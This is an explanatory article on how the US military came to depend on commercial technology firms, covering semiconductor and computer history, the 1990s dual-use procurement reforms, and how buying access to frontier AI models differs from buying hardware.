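# Defence reliance on commercial technology firms and its effects on AI developers

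## What does it mean for armed forces to depend on commercial technology?

Armed forces depend on commercial technology when their equipment, or the research behind it, comes from companies that earn most of their money from civilian customers. In the United States, this roughly reverses the early Cold War arrangement, when military contracts paid for much of the early development of computers and semiconductors and civilian industry then adopted the results. The newest commercial suppliers are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Their customers are overwhelmingly civilian, but one exception is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

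Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. Taken literally, that definition covers nearly everything, including boots. The lawyer Clark McFadden used the term more narrowly when he moderated a session in the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997), reserving it for technology with a significant government application, especially in national security, as well as a private one. GPS is a clear example because it guides both bombs and delivery vans.

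A spin-off is a civilian use of technology that began in a military programme. The Internet grew out of ARPANET, a Pentagon network from the late 1960s, and Goodman (1996), in *The Information Technologies and Defense*, counts it among the most notable by-products of defence contracts. Spin-on is the reverse, the use of civilian technology in military equipment, and it is not new. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T wanted a substitute for the repeaters and relays that long-distance calling would otherwise need in huge numbers (Mowery, *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*). Within a few years the Army was putting transistors in its radios. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper, reports no evidence that military demand played a significant part in the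 transistor's invention. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* calls military applications the primary driver for the invention of semiconductors, a description that fits the integrated circuit, which combines many transistors on one chip, better than it fits the transistor.

Demand-pull and technology-push describe why a military adopts a technology. Under demand-pull, the military needs the technology to meet a threat or carry out a mission. The United States, for example, developed stealth aircraft to get through the Soviet Union's deep air-defence network. Under technology-push, the military adopts something that work done for other purposes has made available. According to a footnote in Goodman's study, plans for the F-22 fighter reportedly gave it two computers, each with more raw power than a top supercomputer of about 1991. Goodman could not quite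 see why the aircraft needed so much computing power, only that it would soon be available. Adoption usually involves both. The transistor came from a telephone company, but the services had their own reasons to want it. A 1952 study had found 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment working unsatisfactorily because of trouble with vacuum tubes, the fragile devices that transistors replaced.

### How the balance shifted

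The first large American digital computers were military projects. Army Ordnance funded ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania designed to calculate artillery firing tables, though it was not fully working until after the war. At least 19 government-funded projects produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955, according to Mowery, and IBM gained experience by supplying more than 50 large machines for SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s. IBM also counted on government demand for its model 650, which sold 1,800 and was the decade's biggest commercial success. When IBM was deciding whether to put the machine into full development, it forecast 250 sales, including 50 to the federal government.

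Civilian demand kept growing, and by 1966 the federal government had no more than 10% of the country's computers. By the mid-1970s, Goodman writes, IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation were making on the order of 10,000 machines a year, the great majority for civilians. The shift was slower for the most powerful computers, which were still needed for code-breaking and nuclear weapons design. In 1972 the federal government bought more than 40% of them.

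Military demand helped to create the market for chips, then became a small part of it. Private firms were sceptical of integrated circuits at first, and in 1962 the government bought all $4 million worth that American firms shipped. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force for the Minuteman II missile. These orders led to large-scale production, which lowered costs. Each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of early semiconductor devices by 20–30%. Civilian manufacturers then found uses for integrated circuits. By 1978 the market had reached about $2.1 billion and the government's share had dropped to 10%, though it was spending some fifty times as many dollars as in 1962.

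The table shows Slomovic's series for all semiconductors beside Mowery's for integrated circuits. "Government" includes NASA, the CIA and the atomic energy and aviation agencies as well as the Pentagon.

| Year | Government share of all US semiconductor shipments | Government share of US integrated-circuit sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | – |
| 1960 | 48% | – |
| 1962 | 39% | 100% |
| 1965 | 28% | 55% |
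| 1969 | 17% | 36% |
| 1974 | 9% | 20% |
| 1977 | 12% | – |
| 1978 | – | 10% |

The sources give different figures for some of the years in between (for integrated circuits in 1965, Slomovic gives 72% and Mowery gives 55%), but they show the same direction of change.

Goodman writes that the Pentagon consumed most of the world's advanced electronics in the early 1960s but made up less than 1% of the American market by the mid-1990s. The first claim holds for integrated circuits but perhaps not for electronics as a whole, since the entire federal government took 48% of US semiconductor shipments at the 1960 peak. The 1% figure comes only from *The Economist* and seems to describe a broader market than chips. For chips, a military share under 10% is well supported. Slomovic cites an estimate of 7% of semiconductor sales in the mid-1980s, and Mowery puts the share of integrated-circuit sales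 at under 10% by the 1990s.

The technical lead shifted to the commercial market, as sales had. According to Mowery, by the 1970s chips that met military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, though they withstood heat and vibration better. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) dates the change a little later, with commercial development beginning to outpace government efforts in the 1980s.

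### Who pays for the research

Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief in the mid-1990s, told a National Research Council session that commercial industry had passed the Pentagon in research and development (R&D) spending in 1965. The federal government as a whole was still paying for 67% of American R&D in 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021), probably because it was also funding the space race. Space flight accounted for 39% of the growth in federal R&D between 1955 and 1966, almost as much as defence.

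The federal share of American R&D spending shrank after 1960 because business spending grew faster, not because of budget cuts. Between 1960 and 2019, federal R&D spending more than doubled in real terms, while business R&D spending grew to more than fifteen times its 1960 level. American defence R&D meanwhile fell from 36% of the world total to 3.1%, which the Congressional Research Service attributes mainly to faster growth in other countries. The Department of Defense's *Dual Use Technology* (1995), the policy paper behind some of that decade's purchasing reforms, acknowledged that defence spending had lost much of its "once central role" in driving innovation.

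American companies now spend far more on R&D than the Pentagon does. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates total American R&D at $993 billion for 2024, with business paying for about three-quarters. The Pentagon committed $97.9 billion to R&D that fiscal year, according to the center's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, so companies spent between seven and eight dollars for every Pentagon dollar. This ratio is crude because much business R&D, including most drug development, has little to do with weapons. The Pentagon also remains the dominant funder in engineering, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). Its R&D request for fiscal 2026 was $112.9 billion, up 23%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D)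 Funding*.

### Products, research and single firms

"Dependence" covers at least three situations here, and a military that wants to escape them needs a different remedy for each.

The simplest form of dependence is on commercial products, where the military buys goods that firms make for civilians or builds them into its weapons. At the National Research Council session, Kaminski gave the example of the Crusader, a mobile artillery piece then in development, which was to have a diesel engine from Perkins in the United Kingdom. If the supply of such a product fails, the military can look for another maker or pay for a special version, which may be slow and expensive but is an ordinary purchasing problem.

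Armed forces also depend on commercial research spending, even when they buy nothing off the shelf. A defence contractor can build a radar with no civilian market and still rely on design software, manufacturing methods and trained engineers that civilian sales have paid for. To replace these, the Pentagon would have to match the research budgets of whole industries. Goodman thought it could not afford to, and argued that American military strength had come to depend on the civilian sector.

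Depending on one particular firm is different from depending on commercial technology, and it can happen even where there is no civilian market. The Pentagon, for example, has long worried about keeping open the few shipyards able to build nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. A military can also buy commercial parts without depending on any one company. When integrated circuits were new, the armed services required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another domestic producer able to make an identical part. Mowery explains that firms had to exchange designs and enough know-how for the copy to match. Suppliers later found ways to limit this sharing. Slomovic notes that in a Pentagon chip programme of the 1980s, IBM combined the programme's technology with its own proprietary technology, which the Pentagon could not force it to hand over.

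### Why a small customer has little say

A customer's bargaining power depends largely on how much the seller would lose if the customer left. Suppose a chip maker has sales of $10 billion, of which the military buys 1%. If the military threatens to leave unless it gets a radiation-proof version, the firm risks losing at most $100 million in sales, and less in profit. But making that version would take engineers, factory time and testing away from customers who buy $9.9 billion worth of chips. The firm will often do better to refuse or quote a very high price. Discounts are also unattractive if other customers are likely to hear of them and ask for the same.

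Slomovic lists further reasons why chip makers were reluctant to supply the military. It wanted chips that worked across wider ranges of temperature and radiation, and it imposed its own stringent reliability programme. Its orders fluctuated unpredictably, and it expected firms to keep supplying the same chip for a weapon's whole life, long after civilian buyers had moved on.

Around 1980 the Pentagon tried to regain some influence over the chip industry by funding the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme. It was planned to take six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives and treats it as evidence of how little influence the government had left in a commercial market. Slomovic, writing while the programme was still under way, says that the first phase met its technical goals.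 But only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting the new chips. Intel, which had refused to take part from the beginning, was about to unveil a commercial processor with over a million transistors.

A sole buyer, by contrast, has power over its suppliers because they have nowhere else to sell the product. McFadden told the National Research Council session that the Pentagon could once impose its own terms on research contracts and regularly disregard the commercial effects. The second-source rule dates from that period. Few companies would give their designs to a competitor to please a customer worth 1% of sales, but in 1962 the government was the entire market for integrated circuits. But a sole buyer has to cover the whole cost of keeping its suppliers in business, and it has less power when there is only one supplier, because then neither side can easily leave.

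A government also has leverage that doesn't depend on its market share, because it can classify technology, pass laws and sue. According to Slomovic, Bell Labs was so worried that the military would classify the transistor that it told the services about it only a week before the public announcement. In 1956, AT&T settled a federal antitrust suit, which led it to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

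### Buying access to an AI model

The sale of a chip is a single transaction. After delivery, the military owns the chip and can test it, stockpile it or build it into a missile, and the maker usually doesn't know where it went. An air force that buys an aircraft continues to need spare parts and software upgrades from the maker, but it has the aircraft in its possession and decides when to fly it.

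Customers normally buy access to a frontier AI model, while the seller keeps the model itself. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which developers guard as one of their main assets. The weights are stored on servers in data centres owned by the developer or by a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer's software sends a request over a network and receives text, computer code or an image. Customers pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model processes. A single contract makes the customer dependent on the product, the research behind it and the firm that did the research.

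The developer keeps a good deal of control under this arrangement. It can update a model, which may change how the model behaves, and it can retire old versions, often within a year or two. This suits armed forces badly because they tend to want the same part for decades. The developer also sets a usage policy, which states what customers may do with its models, and can enforce it with filters on the server or by closing an account. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and copies of the model's weights retain those refusals. A chip maker has no comparable way to restrict how a customer uses its chips.

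Contracts can give the military back some control. A cloud company can host the model on a classified network, where the developer may see little or nothing of how the military uses it. The military can also negotiate for a version that stays unchanged for a set period, or for an "all lawful uses" term, which lets it use the model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy would forbid it. Some developers publish their models' weights, which a military can download, copy, modify and keep running without anyone's help, but the most capable models are generally not available this way.

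The old protection against relying on one firm was a second supplier, such as another factory that could make the same chip from the same drawings. This does not carry over easily to AI models either, because two developers' models will answer the same question differently. A military that switches from one to the other must retest every system it built on the first.

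## Why did the Pentagon turn to commercial suppliers in the 1990s, and did it work?

By the early 1990s the Pentagon was a minor customer for chips and computers, yet it still bought much of its equipment from firms, or separate divisions of firms, that sold to almost nobody else. The Clinton administration wanted to merge this defence industry with the civilian one. The policy, which advocates called civil-military integration, was to use the same firms, factories, processes and parts for civilian and military products. The administration made its case in two papers published in February 1995, the Department of Defense's *Dual Use Technology* and the White House's *Second to None*.

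### The case for buying commercial

Money was the most pressing reason. Spending on weapons and supplies had fallen by more than half since the height of the Cold War, according to the White House, while the cost of producing a weapon had risen by 5–7% a year, after inflation, since the Second World War. At 6% a year, a price doubles in about twelve years, so a budget that halves over the same period buys a quarter as many weapons.

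The Pentagon was also slow. Commercial makers of computers and electronics brought out a new generation every three or four years, whereas the Pentagon typically took ten years or more to develop a system. If engineers choose a fighter's computer at the start of such a programme, it may be two or three generations old when pilots first use it. The Department of Defense thought this would have been a problem even if budgets had stayed at Cold War levels. (The argument assumes that a fighter needs the latest computer, which Goodman doubted.)

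Making products separately for the military was expensive. The military was paying $10 for computer chips nearly identical to ones that sold commercially for $1, and the White House blamed the extra $9 on contractors' overheads and the Pentagon's special requirements. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army needed thousands of GPS receivers quickly. The military model cost $34,000 and would have taken 18 months to arrive, so the Army bought commercial ones for $1,300 each. The White House also said that an industry that served both military and commercial customers could expand faster in a crisis, because its factories would already be running.

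Price comparisons like these tend to overstate the advantage of commercial products. The commercial GPS receivers involved some loss of performance, which the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) mentions and the White House paper does not. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995, gave a similar warning in *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994). A military telephone for classified calls reportedly cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent, but the commercial one came out several months later and used cheaper, better technology. The price gap is also much smaller for whole weapons than for single parts. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* (1997) cites estimates of up to 15 times the commercial price for particular items, but at most 25% extra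 for total systems.

### What kept commercial firms away

The reformers' favourite story also came from the Gulf War, when the Air Force placed an emergency order for 6,000 commercial two-way radios from Motorola and waived all its technical specifications. The law still required officials to certify that the government was getting the lowest available price. Motorola's commercial division didn't keep the records needed to show this, and nobody at the company would sign because a misstatement might count as a felony. In the end the Japanese government bought the radios and donated them to the war effort.

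The underlying difficulty was how the Pentagon set prices. A fighter jet has one buyer and often one maker, so no market sets its price. The government instead pays the maker's costs plus a profit, and has to check those costs. Contractors therefore had to admit government auditors and track parts and working hours for each contract, in far more detail than a commercial firm needs. A company that put military and civilian work in one factory risked having to run the whole factory this way. Executives at an Office of Technology Assessment workshop blamed accounting procedures for 90% of the separation between military and civilian work within their firms.

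Companies also worried about having to share technical data. The government often demanded rights to the designs and manufacturing methods behind what it bought, which helped it find a second supplier or repair the equipment later. A firm that depended on commercial sales could lose its main advantage over competitors by granting those rights.

The military's 31,000 specifications and standards were a further obstacle, as many prescribed how to make an item as well as what it had to do. The leading American maker of shotgun ammunition had three automated machines that each made 240 rounds a minute. Military specifications prohibited the company from using these machines for nearly identical military shells, so it made those by older methods at fewer than 100 rounds a minute in total. According to the White House, the company kept supplying the military only out of patriotism.

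Most of these rules had a sensible purpose. Cost accounting was meant to catch fraud and overcharging, standard parts made equipment easier to repair in the field, and special contract clauses helped small and minority-owned businesses. Each rule also had defenders inside and outside the Pentagon, which helps explain why two decades of earlier reform attempts had achieved so little.

The combined effect was large. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 206 prime contractors (firms that deal directly with the government) in 1992. It found that 39% kept their government and commercial operations apart, and only 12% did both kinds of work in the same facilities. Some of that separation would have existed anyway, since companies often split unrelated products between factories.

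### What the reforms of 1994 changed

On 29 June 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, reversed the Pentagon's rule on specifications. Until then, programme managers had needed a waiver to buy a commercial product. Under Perry's order they needed one to use a military specification, and were supposed to get it only if there was no practical alternative. The Pentagon would instead specify the performance it wanted, such as a jet engine's thrust and durability, and leave the design to the manufacturer.

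Congress dealt with the legal obstacles in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which President Clinton signed that October. The act made commercial products the preferred choice for federal agencies. It exempted these products from many of the laws that required companies to hand over information they didn't collect for other customers. It also broadened the definition of "commercial" to cover products not yet on the market and some that the maker had modified for the government, such as a radio receiver adapted to handle encrypted messages.

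Another part of the act raised the ceiling for simplified purchasing from $25,000 to $100,000. Purchases below $100,000 made up 90% of the government's transactions but only 10% of its spending, so the change saved a great deal of paperwork without affecting spending on weapons.

The act made it easier for the Pentagon to buy products already sold to civilians, but it was still difficult to make military and civilian goods in the same factory. A company selling the Pentagon an ordinary commercial computer could now avoid most of the special accounting, but a company making a missile part could not, even if the part came off the same production line as a car component. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that most defence spending would stay under the old cost-based system.

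### The three pillars

In its papers, the administration treated purchasing reform as the foundation of the policy and based three "pillars" on it, each a way of spending money.

The Department of Defense put $2.06 billion into research on dual-use technology in fiscal 1995, mainly for information technology, advanced materials, manufacturing and simulation. This was about a quarter of its science and technology budget and did not include basic research. The Pentagon reasoned that if it was going to buy from commercial companies, it had an interest in keeping American ones ahead in the fields it cared about. It also promised to claim fewer rights to patents and technical data, on the grounds that it could benefit by buying the finished product.

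This was a change from the older belief that military research would reach civilian use on its own. An influential criticism of that belief was *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, the future defence secretary Ashton Carter and two others. The Congressional Research Service cites the book in explaining that successful spin-offs had depended on the Pentagon as an early buyer, a role that its smaller procurement budget might no longer allow.

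The second pillar was making military and commercial products on the same production lines. Hughes Aircraft and Delco Electronics were already making a military radar chip and a commercial version on one line, and could switch between them in under two hours. The Air Force was trying to have circuit boards for the F-22 fighter built on a line at the manufacturer TRW that also made boards for trucks. It hoped to save 30–50%, but had to work around its own contracting procedures to avoid disrupting TRW's commercial business.

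The third pillar was to put commercial parts into weapons. An industry task force was looking for places where commercial chips in plastic packages could replace military chips in expensive ceramic ones. Such substitutions are awkward in existing weapons, and both papers insisted that engineers had to design new weapons around commercial parts from the start.

The test case was the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone. The Pentagon set one absolute requirement, a price of no more than $10 million per aircraft, and let bidders compromise on everything else to meet it. Fourteen teams submitted proposals, many of them partnerships between defence contractors and commercial companies. The Global Hawk was a technical success, but production aircraft cost far more than $10 million each.

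### How much could the two industries share?

Nobody in government knew how separate the defence and commercial industries were. The Pentagon had not collected the figures, and its first estimates varied widely depending on the definition used. The Army estimated that about 45% of its procurement money went on items that needed no new development, but this included existing military equipment. The Pentagon counted only expensive items and their major components, and found that 6.9% of the money went on commercial products.

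The Office of Technology Assessment therefore ran a trial survey. It randomly selected 20 of the 541 industrial sectors that sold something to national defence, giving those that contributed more a better chance of selection. Three came up twice and one had faulty data, which left 16 sectors that accounted for over 40% of national security spending in 1992. Staff then asked people in each sector how much of their work was already integrated, what stood in the way and how much would change after reform. They measured value added, so they counted an engine under its maker and not under the company that built the aircraft.

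| How private firms did defence work | Estimated share in 1994 | Possible share after reform |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at a commercial market price | 15% | about 45% |
| Used mostly shared processes | 46% | about 30% |
| Kept defence work separate | 40% | about 25% |

The middle row falls because more work would leave shared operations than enter them. About 15% of the total would move in from separate operations, while roughly twice that much would move out to ordinary commercial sale. The study called its estimates suggestive, which seems right because the sample is small and the second column records what people in the industry expected from reforms that had barely begun.

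Some defence work would stay separate from commercial industry under any reform. Nuclear submarines, tanks and fighters have no civilian market. The Navy was ordering an aircraft carrier only about once every five years, too seldom to interest a commercial manufacturer, and the government deliberately isolated nuclear weapons work. The ammunition industry was more than 90% separate and likely to remain so.

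Integration was easier further down the supply chain. The AMRAAM air-to-air missile contained no major commercial components, and 44% of the companies supplying its two prime contractors got more than three-quarters of their business from the government. The next layer of suppliers was far more commercial. Some firms at the bottom, which made things like wire and basic materials, may not have known they were supplying the military.

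This pattern limited the savings. The lower layers were the easiest to integrate, but they were largely integrated already and received relatively little of the money. The prime contractors' own work accounted for $99 billion of the $180 billion that went to private firms for national security in 1992. The 20–60% savings reported on individual products could not be applied directly to the whole budget. If moving 15% of defence work into shared factories made that work 20% cheaper, the overall saving would be 3%. The study estimated that all the reforms together would most likely save 5–10%, and that savings on new weapons would take seven to ten years to appear. It concluded that access to commercial technology might matter more than the savings.

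### Flat-panel displays

Flat screens were the kind of product the reformers had in mind. They were replacing cathode-ray tubes in cockpits, tanks and ships, and laptop makers wanted them in large numbers. In a companion volume of case studies, also titled *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment put the world market at $6.5 billion in 1993 and cited forecasts of up to $40 billion by 2000. By some estimates, the military accounted for as little as 1% of the market. The F-22 fleet, then planned at 422 aircraft with seven screens each, needed about 3,000 displays.

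Almost all of the flat-panel display industry was in Japan. Sharp alone had 55% of the market for active-matrix screens, the type best suited to cockpits, and Japanese companies had invested an estimated $3 billion in factories. The Pentagon complained that it could not rely on overseas suppliers for customised displays or for early access to new technology. In April 1994 it announced the National Flat Panel Display Initiative. Companies that built high-volume factories in the United States could compete for grants covering half the cost of their research on next-generation screens.

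Military and commercial displays differed technically, but not by much. A cockpit display must be readable in direct sunlight, which takes some 200 times the brightness of a commercial screen, and it must work in both Arctic cold and desert heat. According to the case study, careful packaging could supply some of this ruggedness, perhaps as a separate step so that civilian customers wouldn't have to pay for it. Japanese factories were already making components for both markets.

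The commercial gap with Japan was much wider. The main American maker of active-matrix screens, Optical Imaging Systems, had been building about 3,000 a year, essentially by hand. Its new Michigan plant cost $100 million, half of it from the Pentagon, and could make 40,000 a year. The Pentagon expected to need an average of 25,000 displays a year from all suppliers over the following decade, so the plant needed civilian customers to run at full capacity. It had some, including Boeing, which used its screens in the 777. But even at full capacity, the plant's output would have been a small fraction of Japan's, and the cost of making screens depends heavily on volume. The company closed in 1998.

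The initiative could be defended as insurance against a foreign supplier refusing to sell. But it was far too small to create a competitive industry, because subsidising one factory did not give the Pentagon the purchasing power it had in the integrated circuit market in 1962.

### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The best-known dual-use programme was the Technology Reinvestment Project. Congress approved it in 1992 despite the Bush administration's reluctance, and President Clinton launched it in early 1993. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran it with help from civilian departments. It cost about $440 million a year.

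The designers of the Technology Reinvestment Project wanted to avoid the fate of the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which had ended up producing chips only for the military. Applicants had to form teams that combined defence contractors with commercial companies, universities or national laboratories. They paid at least half the cost and had to show that the technology could be commercially viable within five years, without further federal money. Jay Stowsky's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) puts the average award at about $5.8 million. Each federal dollar attracted $1.33 from other sources.

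One effort developed a turbo alternator for hybrid engines. The Army wanted tanks that gave off less heat, which would make them harder for infrared sensors to find, and cities wanted cleaner buses. Another effort adapted commercial simulation software to train military surgeons, who see shrapnel wounds that civilian trainees rarely meet. When nobody knew which technology would work best, the project funded several. It backed three approaches to night-vision sensors that work without cooling, which police and firefighters could use as well as soldiers.

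Stowsky thought the project was well run and blamed politics for its failure to last. The administration had promised too many things to too many people. ARPA's managers saw a military research programme, but Clinton called it "Operation Restore Jobs" and presented it as help for defence workers who had lost their jobs when the Cold War ended. Trade unions and peace groups lost interest when few jobs appeared. Defence contractors didn't much like having to compete alongside commercial firms for modest grants. Because the contests were fair, members of Congress had little chance to steer money to their own districts, which kept waste down but left the project with little political support. A federal programme that put manufacturing advice centres in more than 30 states did much better in the same Congress.

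Stowsky also describes a problem that better politics would not have solved. The easiest way to convince the Pentagon that a grant was justified was to show that industry would not do the work without it. But companies often decline to develop something because civilians won't pay for it, so this test favoured features that only the military wanted. If a company would have done the work anyway, critics could say that taxpayers' money was merely replacing private money. Many winners said that the grant had only speeded up their existing plans.

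Some projects fall between these extremes, with a good civilian market that is too distant or uncertain for private investors. The Technology Reinvestment Project targeted these, but it is nearly impossible to prove in advance that a particular proposal fits this description. Stowsky thought speed was a better justification for funding, since the Pentagon benefits if a useful product arrives a few years early.

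Congress was already tightening its control of the Technology Reinvestment Project before the Republicans won both houses in November 1994. The new 104th Congress then required that representatives of the armed services hold a majority on the panels that selected projects, and that the Pentagon report each new project's military objective before spending money on it. GAO's *Technology Reinvestment Project* (1995), testimony by the government's auditors that May, describes the shift towards military needs. Many members supported dual-use technology in principle but thought a shrinking defence budget should not pay to commercialise products. Congress eliminated the programme in fiscal 1996. Two smaller programmes with closer ties to military needs replaced it, and by 1997 the administration was planning to end separate funding for dual-use projects.

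The project's defenders drew the opposite lesson, that the Pentagon should do much more of this. The Potomac Institute assembled a panel of retired senior officers and industry figures, led by Al Gray, a former Marine general. The panel concluded that dual-use development could greatly improve both the cost and the capability of weapons, and that buying commercial should be the rule. Where no commercial product met a military need, it wanted the services to consider changing the need. DARPA paid for this study of its own programme, so the praise warrants some caution. The panel's list of lessons also supports Stowsky's point. The panel said that the commercial market was the main reason companies took part, and also that military needs must dictate which projects to fund.

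The defenders valued the project's use of flexible contracts outside the ordinary procurement rules, and the panel thought the project could not have worked without them. These contracts included other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon has since used with frontier AI developers.

### What the reforms achieved

The early evidence on savings is favourable but weak. The Congressional Research Service reported in 1997 that the Pentagon claimed savings of at least $2 billion from the change in specifications alone. That figure covered a limited number of programmes, and the Pentagon admitted that it could not estimate the total. Spread over two years, $2 billion is less than 1% of what the military paid private firms in 1992. This is consistent with the Office of Technology Assessment's forecast of 5–10%, since most of those savings were not due for years, but it doesn't confirm the forecast.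 The Congressional Research Service gave no figures on whether weapons arrived sooner or how many new companies began selling to the Pentagon.

It was more worried about the people carrying out the policy. The new rules allowed programme managers to buy commercial products but gave them little reason to take the risk. If equipment failed, an officer who had followed a military specification had a defence, while one who had chosen a commercial substitute would have to explain the decision. The armed services had also been slow to start dual-use programmes of their own.

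In 2016 the data-analysis company Palantir sued the Army over its plan to pay for the development of a new intelligence system when Palantir already sold a similar product. The US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had broken the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 by failing to determine properly whether a commercial product would meet its needs, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. Palantir could therefore enforce the act in court, but the Army was still not following it 22 years after it passed.

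In April 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders favouring commercial products. One called for a "first preference" for them in defence purchasing. The other, a government-wide order, required officials to get higher approval before buying a custom-made product, much as Perry had required a waiver for milspecs in 1994. The need to repeat the instruction suggests that the earlier one had not made commercial buying the norm.

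The reforms worked best where the Pentagon could buy a product already on sale and use it with little change. They did less for factories that made both commercial and military goods, because the old accounting rules still applied to anything made only for the military. Attempts to steer commercial industry with research grants were the least successful, because the grants were small compared with private investment and Congress wanted a military justification for each grant.

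## Does military demand for advanced technology depend on a healthy commercial sector?

The reformers of the 1990s believed that American military strength would increasingly depend on commercial industry. People who hold this view often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that armed forces cannot get the most advanced technology unless a strong civilian industry develops it. The second is that they want the technology largely because that industry offers it, whether or not an enemy makes it necessary. The third is that having the technology wins wars. Each can be true without the others. For example, a military could depend entirely on civilian chip makers and have good military reasons for buying the chips, but still lose a war.

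In his 1996 essay, Goodman thought that the American military depended on civilian industry, and that what industry could offer had come to drive military purchases more than any enemy did. He thought the results in war were mixed.

### Computers without an enemy

Goodman thought it unclear when anyone would have built digital computers without the military demand of the Second World War and the early Cold War. The Soviet Union then gave the Pentagon a clear reason to keep improving them. The United States tried to offset larger Soviet forces with better equipment, and treated cost as secondary. The Navy, for example, used computers to process underwater sound rather than trying to match the size of the Soviet submarine fleet. It could detect Soviet submarines from several times as far away as they could detect American ones.

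As civilian computing outgrew military computing from the 1970s, the Soviet threat and the supply of civilian computing technology reinforced each other for a while. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American military kept adding computers to its weapons, perhaps even faster than before, which Goodman compared to clapping with one hand.

No other country was attempting anything similar. The United States spent $298 billion on defence in 1993, more than the next five countries combined. A later estimate put the combined defence spending of the six "rogue" states (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria) at $15 billion. Earlier military revolutions had been contests between countries. Germany, Japan and the United States soon built rivals to Britain's dreadnought battleships. Between the world wars, the American and Japanese officers who worked out how to fight with aircraft carriers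 had a good idea whom they would be fighting.

Goodman also talked to about 100 officers, officials and people in industry. When he asked why a capability was desirable, they often answered that the technology was available. They almost never mentioned a threat until he asked for one, and then they gave generalities or examples from the Cold War and the Gulf War. He found plenty of other motives. Computers seemed likely to reduce staffing, and upgrading an old tank or bomber was cheaper than replacing it. New technology also helped the services defend their favourite programmes when budgets were falling. The Pentagon was even using computer simulations to come up with enemies, most of which resembled Iraq or the former Soviet Union.

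Goodman saw one motive as partly a response to a need and partly a result of the technology available. He thought the American public would no longer accept heavy casualties, or a large conscript army, in wars that did not threaten the country. A government that still wanted to intervene abroad would therefore have to replace soldiers with computers wherever it could.

Goodman closes the essay by asking whether anything could justify a computer-based transformation costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and offers three possible answers. The armed forces could keep improving what they had, since no enemy required anything more drastic. They could prepare for a future rival, which he thought they could do without urgency and at a fraction of the cost. Or the United States could take on keeping order around the world, which would require it to win quickly, precisely and with almost no casualties.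 Technology might be the only workable way to do that. He did not think the existing budget of $250–300 billion a year was obviously justified.

His interviews are suggestive at best, because they were informal and the people who operate a system may not know why somebody decided to buy it. Timing is also a problem, since weapons take so long to develop that a military waiting for a rival to appear will probably be late.

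The complaint that the Pentagon has no comparable opponent was fair for many years but is now out of date. Goodman had grouped China with Iran as a regional power whose military computing fell far short of America's. A companion piece, *War, Information*, listed China with Brazil and Egypt among countries whose forces relied overwhelmingly on mechanical and electrical technology. In 2018, however, the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy made long-term competition with China and Russia its main priority. An early study of Chinese military AI contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that China's military investment in AI was roughly equal to America's. But China's rise doesn't prove that the purchases of the 1990s were wise, because much of that equipment was old by the time China became the main concern.

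Competition between militaries also makes it harder to tell demand-pull from technology-push. Goodman noticed that in the Cold War each superpower felt threatened by the technology that the other's industry was pushing into its forces. Something similar is happening with AI, where companies develop a model for office workers and programmers, one military adopts it because it is available, and the other side then has to respond to a real threat.

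### What the Soviet Union could not copy

The Soviet Union is an example of a superpower without a strong civilian computer industry. It had world-class mathematicians and, by the mid-1950s, electronic computers of its own, but from the late 1960s it and its allies spent about two decades copying American commercial machines. Goodman describes two large programmes. The ES series, also called Ryad, reproduced the functions of IBM's System/360 and 370 mainframes, and the SM series did the same for some of Digital Equipment Corporation's smaller PDP and VAX computers. The programmes eventually had some success, but the copies never matched the originals in technology, reliability or numbers, and the American companies kept bringing out better machines.

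Soviet buyers struggled even when they could get Western equipment. In the mid-1980s ALMAZ, an enterprise near Moscow that made air-defence missiles, tried to obtain a system for manufacturing large circuit boards through European middlemen. It paid at least two to three times the normal price and had not produced a single board by the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. Technology that did work tended to stay with the organisation that received it, because Soviet military and civilian industries shared very little with each other. Some imports were more successful, such as machine tools illegally imported from the Japanese company Toshiba, which helped make Soviet submarines significantly quieter.

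By the end of the Cold War, the United States led even in tank quality, a Soviet strength since the 1930s, because its designers used computers to design the armour and its crews used them to aim. The Soviet Union was by then spending perhaps 18–20% of its economic output on the military contest, compared with 5–6% in the United States.

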